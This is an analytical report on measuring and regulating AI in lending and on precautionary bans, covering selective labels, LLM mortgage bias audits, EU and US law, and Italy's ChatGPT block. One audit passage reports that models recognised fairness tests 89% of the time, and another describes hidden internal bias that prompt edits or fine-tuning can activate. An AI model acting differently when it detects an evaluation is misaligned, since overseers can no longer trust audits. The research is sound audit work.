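A lending model poses two risks. It may predict default badly, so that the bank refuses people who would have repaid or leaves others with debts they cannot pay. It may also refuse people unfairly, for example by turning down women more often than their finances justify. A model can have one problem without the other, since it may be accurate on average but misjudge a small minority, or predict default equally badly for everyone. To measure the first risk, researchers need to know whether refused applicants would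 have repaid. To measure the second, they also need to know which group each applicant belongs to, and US law generally bars lenders from collecting that information outside the mortgage market.

### What a lender never finds out

Researchers call the first difficulty the selective labels problem because the lender learns the outcome, or "label", only for the people it selected. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) treats it as a missing-data problem.

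Suppose 1,000 people apply to a bank for a loan. A model predicts each applicant's chance of default, and the bank refuses the 300 applicants above 20% and approves the other 700. Two years later, 35 of the 700 (5%) have defaulted. The bank can now check the model's predictions for the people it approved, but not for the 300 it refused, who never had a loan to repay. It then uses only the 700 to train and test its next model.

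| Share of the 300 who would have defaulted | Refused applicants who would have repaid | Default rate if the bank had approved everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 270 | 6.5% |
| 40% | 180 | 15.5% |
| 70% | 90 | 24.5% |

All three rows fit the bank's records equally well. In the first, the model was wrong about the group as a whole. In the second and third, the group's actual risk was above 20%, so the refusals made commercial sense even though many members would have repaid.

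Even with ten million applicants, the bank would not know how many of those it refused would have repaid, although it would know the default rate among approved borrowers almost exactly. The rule of three works only if somebody sees the result of every test. A regulator that applied the upper-bound rule to wrongful refusals could therefore never pass a lending model on its ordinary records, because those records would look the same even if every refused applicant would have repaid.

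Fairness measures have the same gap. Suppose approved men and approved women both default at a rate of 5%, but 80% of the refused women would have repaid, compared with 50% of the refused men. Judging from its records, the bank would seem to treat men and women equally. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) warns that measuring disparity only among accepted applicants misses any disparity among rejected ones.

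Lenders often use the outcomes of similar borrowers to guess whether refused applicants would have repaid, a method called "reject inference". The guess goes wrong if refused applicants differ from those borrowers in ways their files do not record. Kozodoi (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, found that reject inference had only modest potential to improve scoring models. Correcting the way lenders evaluate their models was more promising, and using the corrected evaluation to decide how many applicants to accept raised profit by about 8%.

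Another approach uses disagreement between decision-makers. A lenient loan officer may approve applicants whom a strict colleague would refuse, and those loans provide some of the missing outcomes. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) sets out what researchers can infer from such differences. Researchers still learn very little about people whom every officer refuses.

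The most direct remedy is to lend to a random sample of the applicants the model rejects. If the bank lends to 100 of them and 30 default, the 95% interval for the default rate among rejected applicants runs from about 21% to 40%, enough to show that the model was right to put that rate above 20%. The experiment costs the bank 30 bad debts and may leave 30 people worse off financially, so the loans should be small. But the bank can run it while still lending by its old method, then use the results to test any new model. A ban on AI in lending could therefore still let banks gather the evidence needed to lift it.

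### Thin files and noisy scores

Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, estimated default among rejected mortgage applicants without a lending experiment. They used credit records for 50 million anonymous Americans and counted a rejected applicant as defaulting if that person fell at least 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity loan within two years. More than 90% of applicants had at least one loan on their file. Among approved borrowers, default on these other debts predicted mortgage default well.

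They then checked how well a widely used credit score, VantageScore 3.0, predicted default. Its AUC was 7% lower for ethnic minorities than for other applicants, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter than for everyone else. Lenders were therefore more uncertain about the groups they had historically served least.

Blattner and Nelson found that the gap came more from applicants' credit files than from the scoring model. Minority and low-income applicants more often had few past loans, a short history or an earlier default, and differences of this kind explained about half the gap. The model was another possible cause, because American law forbids using race in scoring models and minorities make up a small part of the training data. To test this, Blattner and Nelson built their own models from the records of 364,979 applicants, and some of these models used machine learning and 219 variables.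 Training a separate model for each group or giving the groups equal weight hardly narrowed the gap.

Neither a better algorithm nor a ban on AI would supply a missing credit history, and the older scores that lenders would use under a ban rely on the same files. Blattner and Nelson estimated that if scores were equally precise for everyone, the gap in mortgage approvals would shrink by up to half. Nearly half of the additional approvals for minorities would go to people who had been inefficiently refused. Refusals also make the problem worse, because someone who cannot borrow today will have a thinner file next year.

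This is a problem for precautionary reasoning. Suppose two applicants each have an estimated default risk of 6%, but the plausible range is 5% to 7% for one and 2% to 15% for the other, who recently moved to the country. A bank that rejects anyone whose range extends above 10% will refuse the newcomer. A regulator may have good reason to judge models by the upper end of their estimated risk, but a bank that judges applicants this way will exclude people with little credit history.

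Besides being unreliable because of noise, a score can be consistently too high or too low for a group, and the direction may be surprising. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) audits 79,251 personal loans that a large American online platform made in 2019 without human involvement, comparing the lender's profit across groups of borrowers. If a lender prices risk correctly, loans to different groups should earn similar returns, and a group that earns the lender more has probably paid too much for its risk. Loans to women returned 9.1% a year and loans to men 8.3%. Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7%, and those to white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers between 8.3% and 8.8%.

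The lender withheld its risk scores, so Coots and colleagues rebuilt the model from the same variables. Their version overestimated risk for women and underestimated it for Black borrowers. Adding race and gender corrected both errors, but it would have cut approvals for Black applicants by three percentage points, and American law forbids lenders to use either characteristic. The audit does not show that the platform treated Black applicants well overall, because it covers only people who received loans, and a lender that refused minority applicants at random could pass the same test. The researchers also had to infer race and gender from names and other data.

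### Equally accurate models that disagree

Even a bank with complete records would face another kind of uncertainty, because developers can usually build many models that are about equally accurate but make mistakes about different people. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) observes that a refused loan applicant may have grounds for complaint if an equally accurate model would have approved the loan.

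Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, propose measuring this for each person with a conflict ratio:

conflict ratio = the smaller of (models that approve, models that refuse) / all models

The conflict ratio is 0 if all the models agree and 0.5 if they split evenly. Suppose a bank trains 200 models of similar accuracy. If 198 would approve Anna, her ratio is 0.01. If 110 would approve Ben, his is 0.45, and whether he gets the loan depends heavily on which model the bank chose.

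The most striking figures come from criminal justice rather than lending. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) compared models that predict violent reoffending. Those within 1% of the best gave conflicting predictions for 72.9% of African-Americans and 37.2% of white people. This measure counts a person if even one model gives a different prediction, so it would treat Anna and Ben alike. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) concludes that the overlap between predictions matters more than the number of competing models, and that the problem may be much milder than worst-case counts suggest.

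Frohnapfel and colleagues mainly tested models that predicted whether people had jobs, using American survey data. They found much more conflict between models when they varied the training data than when they trained every model on the same sample. But they included any model within ten percentage points of the best, which was about 78% accurate. A bank would be unlikely to consider a model with 68% accuracy an equal alternative. These results don't show how often lending models conflict, though a bank could measure this for its own applicants by retraining its model a few hundred times.

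Frohnapfel and colleagues argue that the AI Act already calls for this kind of information, because providers of high-risk systems must document accuracy for specific persons. That reading is generous, since the Act refers to specific persons "or groups of persons". A provider could therefore argue that figures for men and women, or for age groups, are enough.

The conflict ratio is useful even without a legal duty. A bank could let the model decide when nearly all versions agree, and have a loan officer ask people like Ben for more documents. This would apply purpose limitation to individual cases and cost far less than barring the model. However, the ratio can miss errors because all 200 models were trained on the same approved borrowers, so they may agree and still be wrong about people the bank has always refused.

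### Audits of language models

General-purpose language models are newer to lending than credit scores, and researchers have mostly tested them with invented or altered applications. Bowen, Stein and colleagues published an early audit, *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Bias in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting*, in 2024. A revised version, *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (2025), describes how they made six copies of each of 1,000 real mortgage applications. The copies differed only in the applicant's race (Black or white) and credit score (one of three).

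OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for the Black applicants and suggested interest rates 0.35 points higher. The approval gap was 13.3 points for an applicant with a weak credit score. Gaps also appeared when the researchers replaced the racial label with a name or a city. Telling the model to "use no bias" closed the approval gap and reduced the interest rate gap to 0.14 points.

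That remedy may be fragile. *AgentFairBench* (2026) cites a hiring experiment in which similar instructions worked in simple prompts but not in ones with realistic detail.

Newer audits have found much smaller gaps, or none. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave open models 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the name was typical of Black or white Americans. The models approved both groups at the same rate, but the models' internal activity differed between the two versions, and the difference grew as they processed the application.

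Tripathy and Buckmann, who work at the Bank of England, then tested whether this hidden information could affect decisions. They calculated the average internal difference between the two groups, multiplied it, and added it to the model's activity partway through an application. Doing this in some layers reversed nearly all the decisions. The effect was much stronger in one direction than the other, and the stronger direction differed between models.

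The researchers conclude that checking outputs is not enough. The reversals are weaker evidence of a practical danger than they seem, because the researchers added 5 to 40 times the natural difference, which would not happen in ordinary lending. Their other tests are more worrying. When they asked a second language model to adjust the prompt, its changes produced bias against Black applicants without openly requesting it. Retraining fewer than 6,000 of the lending model's internal values had a similar effect. A bank could accidentally cause such a change when it adapts a model, so auditing only the original would not be enough.

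Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, put 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They asked each model to rate applicants, accept or reject them, and rank them in groups of four. None of the 36 planned comparisons between racial groups remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Applicants at the top of the list gained about a tenth of a place in the ranking, an effect at least as large as that of race.

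For lending, this is less reassuring than it sounds, because Vohra and Ravikiran's test could not detect or rule out a ranking penalty smaller than about 0.13 places. An earlier study of charitable aid had found a penalty of 0.067 places for one group. Vohra and Ravikiran collected enough data to rule out a penalty of that size in hiring, but not in lending. Their best estimate for lending showed no clear penalty, but the upper bound was still above the chosen limit.

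When the four applications differed only in the applicants' names, the models ranked them equally every time. But they also described the request as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time when asked about its purpose. When the researchers disguised the test by also varying the applicants' finances, only 2% of the answers mentioned fairness or bias, and the rankings still showed no significant racial gap. A regulator should therefore use disguised tests.

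An audit of the final decision can also miss bias in an earlier step. *MortarBench* (2026) tests models that help prepare mortgage applications, including by flagging bank deposits that might come from abroad. On average, the seven models were 65 percentage points more likely to flag a deposit if the paying company's name was not in English. In a country of immigrants, a foreign name is only weak evidence of a foreign payment. An applicant whose employer has a Spanish name might have to produce extra paperwork before anyone considers the loan.

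Simulated applications isolate the effect of a name well because the researcher controls everything else. They cannot test whether a model predicts default correctly, since invented applicants never repay or default. They also miss unfairness that does not depend on the name. A model that refused everyone with a short credit history would pass, because it would treat applications that differ only in name the same way, but it would exclude far more people from some groups than from others. A result for one model and prompt also may not hold for the system that a bank builds from them.

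### The law in Europe

The AI Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use but does not prohibit it. The listing, in point 5(b) of Annex III, covers AI that evaluates individuals' creditworthiness or sets their credit scores, except for systems that detect financial fraud. Article 6(3) exempts listed systems that their providers judge low-risk, but credit scoring normally does not qualify because it involves profiling people.

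Some credit scores could still fall under the ban on social scoring. A bank that considers income, debts and missed payments is well outside the ban, but one that marks people down for their friends or dating habits is much more likely to break it. So is a school that uses parents' credit scores to choose pupils. The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive separately rules out social networks as a source of data for assessing consumers' creditworthiness.

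Data protection law is stricter about whether a human makes the decision. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice applied this to SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan, and she had asked SCHUFA how it calculated her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the banks made the decisions. The Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

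Such decisions are lawful only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent, and the law must protect the people affected. The rule would apply even to a scoring model that never made a mistake, so, like most of Article 5, it is not a response to uncertainty. A bank can avoid the rule by having an employee make the decision, which helps applicants only if the employee sometimes overrules the score.

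Under the EU's July 2026 amendments, the AI Act's requirements for credit scoring will apply from 2 December 2027. As with older medical products, a private bank's existing models stay exempt until their design changes significantly. Banks regularly retrain their scoring models, so how long these exemptions last will largely depend on whether regulators count routine retraining as a significant change.

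The amendments also make fairness easier to measure. Providers of high-risk systems could already process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias, if this was strictly necessary and they applied safeguards. The European Union extended this permission to deployers, such as banks. Without such data, a European bank would struggle to find the kind of error that Coots and colleagues found in the American platform's model.

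### The law in the United States

American fair-lending law has traditionally recognised two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means deciding on the basis of a characteristic such as race. Disparate impact means using a neutral rule that puts one group at a disadvantage without a good enough reason related to creditworthiness. An AI model that has no access to race or sex is much more likely to cause disparate impact than disparate treatment.

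The federal government has largely stopped pursuing disparate impact claims. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed disparate impact from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, effective 21 July 2026, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. The Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing such claims in August, according to Berry (2026), in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*.

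Lenders still face some liability for disparate impact. Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* advised them in April to keep testing for it because the Fair Housing Act and many state laws still covered it. New Jersey has adopted its own rule, which the Mortgage Bankers Association is challenging in federal court. The association argues that the rule pushes lenders towards decisions based on race, as Romero (2026) reports in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*. On 29 October, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts housing association filed the second suit against the CFPB's new rule, which Rouzer (2026) announced in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. Greenberg Traurig, in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, considers it unclear whether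 courts will accept the Bureau's reading of the law.

If the rule survives, lenders will have less incentive to check their models for disparities. The overpricing of women's loans on the online platform appears to have been unintended, and Regulation B no longer treats unintended disparities as discrimination. A lender that looks for them may still create evidence for a lawsuit under state law. The United States will therefore probably have less information about whether lending models are fair, and under the Purpose Limitation passage, that would strengthen the case for barring them.

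### What a bar would leave in place

If a regulator barred AI from lending, banks would still refuse people, based on loan officers' judgment and older statistical scores. Human decisions also show unexplained racial gaps. *Racial Disparities in the U.S. Mortgage Market* found that minority applicants had less access to mortgages than otherwise identical white applicants, even with the same loan officer at the same bank. Gaps in access were smaller where lenders used automated underwriting, although gaps in cost were slightly larger.

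Removing human judgement may bring only a modest gain. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* found that differences in recorded risk factors, such as credit scores and debts, explained most of the racial gap in refusals. A gap of one to two percentage points remained, and risk factors missing from the data explained at least part of it.

Newer methods do not always reduce disparities either. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) summarises a study of American mortgage data in which replacing a traditional model with machine learning increased the differences in outcomes between and within racial groups, mainly because the new model was flexible enough to capture statistical relationships that the simpler one had not. "Automated" can mean anything from fixed rules to a language model, so evidence that automation narrows gaps in access supports keeping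 established systems more than it supports adopting new ones.

The drawbacks of a ban therefore depend on which systems it covers. Tripathy and Buckmann cite several studies from 2024 and 2025 in which language models predicted credit risk less well than established models on data in ordinary tables. If that is still true of current models, a bank loses little by keeping them away from final loan decisions, and could still use them to read documents. A ban on all machine learning in credit scoring would have greater drawbacks, because the lender might have to return to a less accurate score that is just as noisy for people with thin credit files.

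Because of selective labels, lenders see repayment only on the loans they make, so nobody knows how many good customers either loan officers or models turn away. Uncertainty about wrongful refusals is therefore no reason to prefer loan officers. A better reason for caution about AI is that one officer's mistakes affect a few hundred applicants, who can try another bank, whereas a model sold to fifty banks may refuse the same person at all of them. A regulator could compare models with loan officers by requiring lenders that use either method to make small loans to a random sample of the applicants they refuse.

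## What happened when authorities restricted uses before harm was proved

In December 1998, the Council of the EU banned four antibiotics from animal feed, although nobody had proved that this use harmed people. Farmers had long added very low doses to feed because the animals grew faster and needed less food to reach slaughter weight. But scientists had warned since the 1970s that bacteria in the animals could become resistant and pass this resistance on to people, and that doctors might then be unable to treat some dangerous infections. Two manufacturers sued, and the judgments in their cases set out what an EU authority needs before it restricts something whose harm is unproved.

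### The antibiotics judgments

Pfizer was the world's only producer of virginiamycin, one of the antibiotics, and Alpharma was Europe's largest supplier of bacitracin zinc, another of them. Both complained that the Council had tried to exclude all risk and put political convenience before scientific analysis, according to the court press release in Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002). The Court of First Instance, now called the General Court, rejected both claims in September 2002.

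The virginiamycin ban is the more striking precedent, because the EU's own scientific advisers had not supported it. Segnana (2002), in *The Precautionary Principle*, traces the dispute to Denmark, which banned the feed additive after its veterinary laboratory warned that resistance could spread to a related group of human medicines. Danish doctors did not yet use those medicines, so even the laboratory saw no acute threat. In July 1998, the EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition found no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, but said nobody could assess the risk fully without figures on how much resistance passed from livestock to people. A week later, Danish officials submitted further evidence from a study on live rats. The committee replied that it contained nothing new, but the Council still banned virginiamycin.

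In *Alpharma Inc. v Council of the European Union* (2002), the Court of First Instance held that an authority may act before the reality and seriousness of a risk are fully apparent. But the scientific data available at the time must adequately support the existence of a risk, and the measure cannot be based on "mere conjecture which has not been scientifically verified". An authority also may not insist on zero risk, since nobody can prove that an antibiotic in feed will never do any harm.

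A scientific assessment must come first. Independent experts should carry it out openly and as thoroughly as the circumstances allow, but the authority need not wait for a complete assessment if the data do not exist. The authority may also depart from the experts' advice if it gives reasons of at least the same scientific quality. The judges accepted the Council's reasons for banning virginiamycin because the Council had examined the committee's findings and could cite other studies.

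The measure must be proportionate, which means that the authority must choose the least burdensome measure that would work, and its disadvantages must not be out of proportion to the aim. The Court called resistance "a virtually irreversible phenomenon", which helped the Council. The Council had also described the ban as an interim measure that it could reconsider after further investigations.

These tests largely follow the European Commission's 2000 communication on the precautionary principle, which separates the decision whether to act from the decision how to act. An authority may act when the science is insufficient, inconclusive or uncertain, but only if there are also indications of effects more dangerous than the chosen level of protection allows. It must then weigh the interests at stake, consider the alternatives and review the measure as the science develops.

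The judgments establish that the ban was lawful but not that it was wise, because the judges looked only for manifest errors and refused to choose between the scientific views. Segnana approves of this restraint because he thinks elected or politically accountable bodies should decide how much risk a society accepts.

### Applying the tests to an AI tool

Suppose a regulator wants to ban the triage tool that harmed no one in 300 tests, because the upper bound on its rate of serious harm is 1 in 100. The Court would probably not accept this bound alone as sufficient grounds. The bound is high only because the tool has had few tests, and for an untested tool it is 100%. A regulator who treated the upper bound as evidence of danger could therefore ban every new product.

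| What the regulator knows | Would it probably support a ban under the two judgments? |
|---|---|
| Nobody has tested the tool, and there is no evidence against similar tools | No, because the danger is conjecture |
| The tool harmed no one in 300 tests | Not on its own |
| Outside researchers found that similar tools missed many urgent patients | Yes, if the tools share the feature that caused the failures |
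| Official advisers call the evidence insufficient, but several studies point to a serious harm | Yes, if the regulator answers the advisers with reasons of equal scientific quality |

The third row follows the bacitracin zinc case. The scientific committee had given no opinion on that product, but the Court let the Council rely on research about other antibiotics of the same class. A regulator could similarly use the Michigan results on Epic's sepsis model against a new model that also learned to recognise sepsis from billing codes, but not against every medical AI tool.

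A second difficulty is that Raman and colleagues would let a regulator act before the risk reaches the critical level. The Court expects an authority to choose the level of risk it considers unacceptable and then determine from the best available data whether the risk has passed that level. The regulator could avoid this conflict by including uncertainty in the definition of the level. For example, it could declare unacceptable any tool with more than a 20% chance of causing over one serious harm per 1,000 uses. On a flat prior, the tool with 300 clean tests has a 74% chance of exceeding that rate and fails, while the tool with 3,000 has a 5% chance and passes. The Court gives authorities wide discretion in setting the level, though a provider would surely challenge the flat prior.

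In 1999, before the final judgments, the Court's president had accepted a looser argument. According to an announcement by the Court of Justice of the European Union, he refused to suspend the ban while the lawsuits continued because greater resistance in human medicine could not "be ruled out" and would have very serious consequences. His reasoning is close to the Berkeley proposal's, but he was deciding only whether the ban should stay in force until the judges had examined the evidence.

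A licensing law avoids most of these problems. The Court mentions prior authorisation as one way to put the precautionary principle into effect. The EU's medical device rules work this way, so a device with little testing can be refused without proof that it is dangerous. Legislators who want to keep untested AI out of hospitals would therefore face less legal risk with a condition of approval than with a ban.

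A regulator would also struggle to defend a ban on all sepsis models as proportionate if it could instead require each hospital to run a silent test before turning on the alerts.

The judgments are less useful for regulating lending. The Court applied the precautionary principle to measures that protect human health, and wrongly refusing someone a mortgage does not directly threaten their health. A regulator who wanted to bar a scoring model would need another legal basis, such as discrimination law, and would probably have to show more than a wide range of possible error rates.

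### Counting false alarms

Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, tried to find out how often authorities had restricted something that later turned out to be harmless, which critics of precaution say will happen many times. They collected 88 alleged false alarms and concluded that four were false alarms.

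For *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a later chapter for the European Environment Agency, Hansen and Tickner searched the literature for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares" and interviewed people from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. A small number of publications supplied most of the cases. The agency had earlier invited industry representatives to submit examples of needless precaution, but received no suitable ones.

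A case counted as a genuine false alarm only if a regulator had acted on the suspected risk, so a newspaper scare alone was not enough. Later evidence also had to give at least "high confidence" that the risk did not exist. Hansen and Tickner define "high confidence" as 67–95% on a scale borrowed from climate science.

About a third of the 88 cases turned out to be real risks, such as acid rain, which had damaged some sensitive forests. In another third, scientists had not settled the question. The rest included alarms that no regulator had acted on, such as the false claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism. They also included cases where critics had considered only one of several risks, and disputes about a precaution that would have created a new danger.

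The debate over nitrites in bacon belongs to this last group. In the 1970s, American scientists found that these preservatives could form cancer-causing substances in the body, but nitrites also prevent botulism, a rare and often fatal food poisoning. Instead of banning nitrites, the authorities reduced the permitted amount and required producers to add vitamin C or a similar substance, which blocks the harmful reaction. Within a year after an inspection programme began, nearly all bacon had no measurable amount of the cancer-causing substances. The authorities had considered the danger of going without nitrites, and a regulator of triage tools should likewise consider the mistakes nurses make without them.

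All four genuine false alarms were American:

| Case | What the authorities did | Why it was unnecessary |
|---|---|---|
| Southern corn leaf blight, 1971 | Had farmers plant more corn | The blight did not return as they had feared |
| Swine flu, 1976 | Began to vaccinate the whole population | The epidemic never came |
| Saccharin, 1977 | Required a warning label | The sweetener did not pose the suspected cancer risk |
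| Food irradiation | Were slow to allow it | It did not pose the suspected risk to consumers |

Only the delay in approving food irradiation closely resembles purpose limitation, because the authorities withheld permission for a technology. The delay also had a drawback, since irradiation can kill dangerous microbes in food.

After an outbreak of swine flu among soldiers at Fort Dix, one member of the government's vaccine committee suggested producing the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic, which would have kept both options open. The director of the Center for Disease Control and a few colleagues rejected the idea during a break, because they thought distribution would take too long once people were falling ill. The officials had good reason to worry about delay, but they made a mistake in never discussing the alternative properly in the meeting. About 40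 million Americans received the vaccine, and the programme caused some deaths.

Hansen and Tickner counted accusations by critics, so four out of 88, or 4.5%, is not the rate at which precautionary measures are mistaken. Calculating that rate would require a list of all such measures, or a random sample of them. If regulators had taken 200 precautionary measures, four mistakes would be 2%, and if they had taken 2,000, it would be 0.2%. The critics could also have missed many needless rules that were too obscure to attract attention.

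The two conditions also affect the count. None of the unsettled cases counted as false alarms, although some may prove harmless. Counting only the four false alarms and the roughly 29 real risks raises the share of false alarms from 4.5% to about 12%. Neither figure is an error rate, because both depend on which cases the critics chose to attack.

A society that bans a product may never learn whether it was safe, just as a lender may never learn whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Evidence of safety then accumulates slowly, and the ban stays among the unsettled cases. Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is "misplaced". Their work is good evidence that many popular stories about overregulation are wrong, but it does not show how many needless restrictions have gone unnoticed.

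### Italy's ChatGPT order

Authorities have rarely taken a popular AI system away from people who were already using it. Italy's data protection authority did so in early April 2023, when it blocked ChatGPT and opened an investigation into its developer, OpenAI. The authority said OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting and storing masses of personal data to train its models. It lifted the block in late April, after OpenAI responded to its concerns.

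The order was therefore not a bar based on an uncertain risk, because collecting data without a legal basis breaks the GDPR however unlikely it is to harm anyone. OpenAI could also get the block lifted by addressing specific objections, whereas the Purpose Limitation passage provides no way to lift a bar. The block gave economists an unusual chance to measure what people lose when an AI tool suddenly disappears.

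They used a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose 40% of Italian programmers publish some work each day before the block and 37% do so during it, while the share in neighbouring countries falls from 41% to 40%. The Italian share fell by three percentage points, but one of those points probably reflects something that affected everyone, such as an approaching holiday, so the estimated effect of the block is a fall of two points. This estimate is reliable only if Italians would otherwise have followed the same trend as their neighbours.

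Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, applied this method to more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Within three weeks of the order, they reported that output had fallen by about half in the first two working days. They measured output by "releases", versions of a program ready for others to install, and the figure covered only users who listed an employer or other organisation. On an average day, 2.4% of these users published a release, and the block reduced this by 1.2 percentage points. Broader measures of activity did not change significantly, and releases soon recovered.

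The dramatic result disappeared when Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) replaced the earlier version with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, a study of over 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain. They compared the four working days before the block with the four after it, stopping before the Easter holiday. They found no significant overall effect on the amount or quality of work, although Italians resolved fewer of the problems reported in their software.

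Less experienced programmers seemed to benefit from the ban. They were about 10% more likely to record some output in the first two working days, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT's mistakes may have been slowing beginners down. They cite an experiment in which 52% of ChatGPT's answers to programming questions were wrong, and readers overlooked the errors 39% of the time. They also say ChatGPT may have distracted beginners.

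A longer study reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the four-week block until four weeks after it. They found that losing ChatGPT reduced productivity by 6.4% and the use of new programming languages by 8.4%. When access returned, activities such as reviewing other people's code rose by 9.6%. Beginners had gained the most productivity from the tool.

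| | Kreitmeir and Raschky, later version | Bonabi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Over 36,000 | 88,022 |
| Countries compared with Italy | Austria, France, Spain | France, Portugal |
| Period | Four working days on each side | About four months in total |
| Overall effect of the block on output | None that was statistically significant | 6.4% lower |
| Effect on beginners | More output at first | Lower productivity |

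Both results could be right. A beginner might work better for two days without a chatbot's mistakes, then fall behind over a month without its explanations. But the studies also used different measures of output and different comparison countries, so their results may differ for reasons unrelated to the length of time studied. The longer study is more relevant to a regulator, because most bans would last longer than four days.

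Many Italians could also get around the block. Kreitmeir and Raschky found a sudden rise in Google searches for virtual private networks, which can hide a user's location, and in the use of Tor, an anonymising network. Many employers forbid such networks on office computers, but GitHub Copilot, a specialised coding assistant, was still available. If many programmers kept using ChatGPT or switched to another tool, the studies underestimate the effect of losing AI altogether. Bonabi and colleagues tested for this and thought it unlikely to have changed their results much.

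A ban on hospital triage software would be much harder to evade than a ban on therapy chatbots, because hospitals buy the software and keep records of its use, while a person can talk to a general chatbot at home.

*A cautionary tale* (Washington University in St. Louis, 2023) describes a working paper that used changes in Italian companies' stock market value to estimate how much the month-long block on ChatGPT had cost them. Share prices reflect investors' expectations, which may be wrong, but they cover industries that GitHub data does not.

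These researchers all measured the harm the block did, but none measured how much it protected anybody's privacy, so their results cannot show whether it was worth imposing. Before-and-after studies are generally biased towards effects that appear quickly and in large numbers. A programmer's output appears on GitHub the same day, but people may never find out that a company misused their personal data.

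Rare harms pose a similar problem in healthcare. Suppose an emergency department with 60,000 visits a year uses a tool that causes two serious harms per 1,000 patients, and a four-week ban cuts the rate to one per 1,000. The department would expect about nine harms in the four weeks before the ban and five during it. Even if the ban had no effect, a drop at least that large would occur by chance about one time in five. A regulator could learn more by lifting a ban in some hospitals before others, ideally in random order, and comparing them over a year.

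### The American rule for untested government AI

The closest working example of "no evidence, no use" is an American rule for the government's own AI. On 3 April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. Federal agencies had 365 days to document that they followed a set of minimum practices for every "high-impact" use of AI, and had to "safely discontinue" any use that did not comply by then. The rule does not cover national security systems, but the 2024 framework had a similar rule for them.

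A use is high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on matters such as people's rights, health or access to credit. Under the memorandum, diagnosing patients and deciding on federal loan applications are presumed to be high-impact. The memorandum therefore covers both sectors that Raman and colleagues chose as examples, but only where the government itself uses the AI.

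Before using such a system, an agency must test it in a way that reflects the results it expects in practice. It must also assess the system's purpose, data, costs and likely effects, and compare the expected benefits with those of its existing way of working. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment, and a named official must sign to accept the risk. The other practices are ongoing monitoring, staff training, human oversight, a way to appeal and a way for users and the public to give feedback.

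Agencies can gather the evidence the rule requires by running small, temporary pilots. Such a pilot is exempt if the agency's chief AI officer approves it, the people affected can opt in or out where possible, and the agency applies the minimum practices where it can. The officer may also waive a practice in writing if following it would increase risks overall or unacceptably obstruct critical work. The officer must renew the waiver each year, report it to the budget office within 30 days and, in most cases, publish a summary.

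However, the Office of Management and Budget set no limit on how uncertain the test results may be, so an agency that ran 300 tests meets the testing requirement just as one that ran 3,000 does. Agencies must stop using an AI system if they cannot properly reduce its risks, but they decide for themselves what "properly" means. The rule bars a use when the paperwork is missing, but the official who signs off on the risk judges the quality of the evidence.

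Shortly after the deadline of 3 April 2026, reporters asked 28 agencies what they had done. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes the situation at 15 of them:

| Agency | What it told the reporters or published |
|---|---|
| Labor | It had met the requirements and had paused or ended any use that did not |
| Veterans Affairs | It filled in the required fields for 90 high-impact uses and withdrew or retired four others |
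| NASA | It said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but had not finished the independent review or monitoring plans |
| State | It retired one use after a pilot; two others met some requirements but listed no appeals process |
| General Services Administration | It had ended no uses, but its list did not give risk levels |
| Environmental Protection Agency | It reclassified one use as not high-impact; another did not yet meet all requirements |
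| Energy | It reclassified two uses as not high-impact and had a waiver for a third |
| National Science Foundation, Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Small Business Administration | They had identified no high-impact uses |
| Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, Homeland Security | They gave no answer and had published no updated list |

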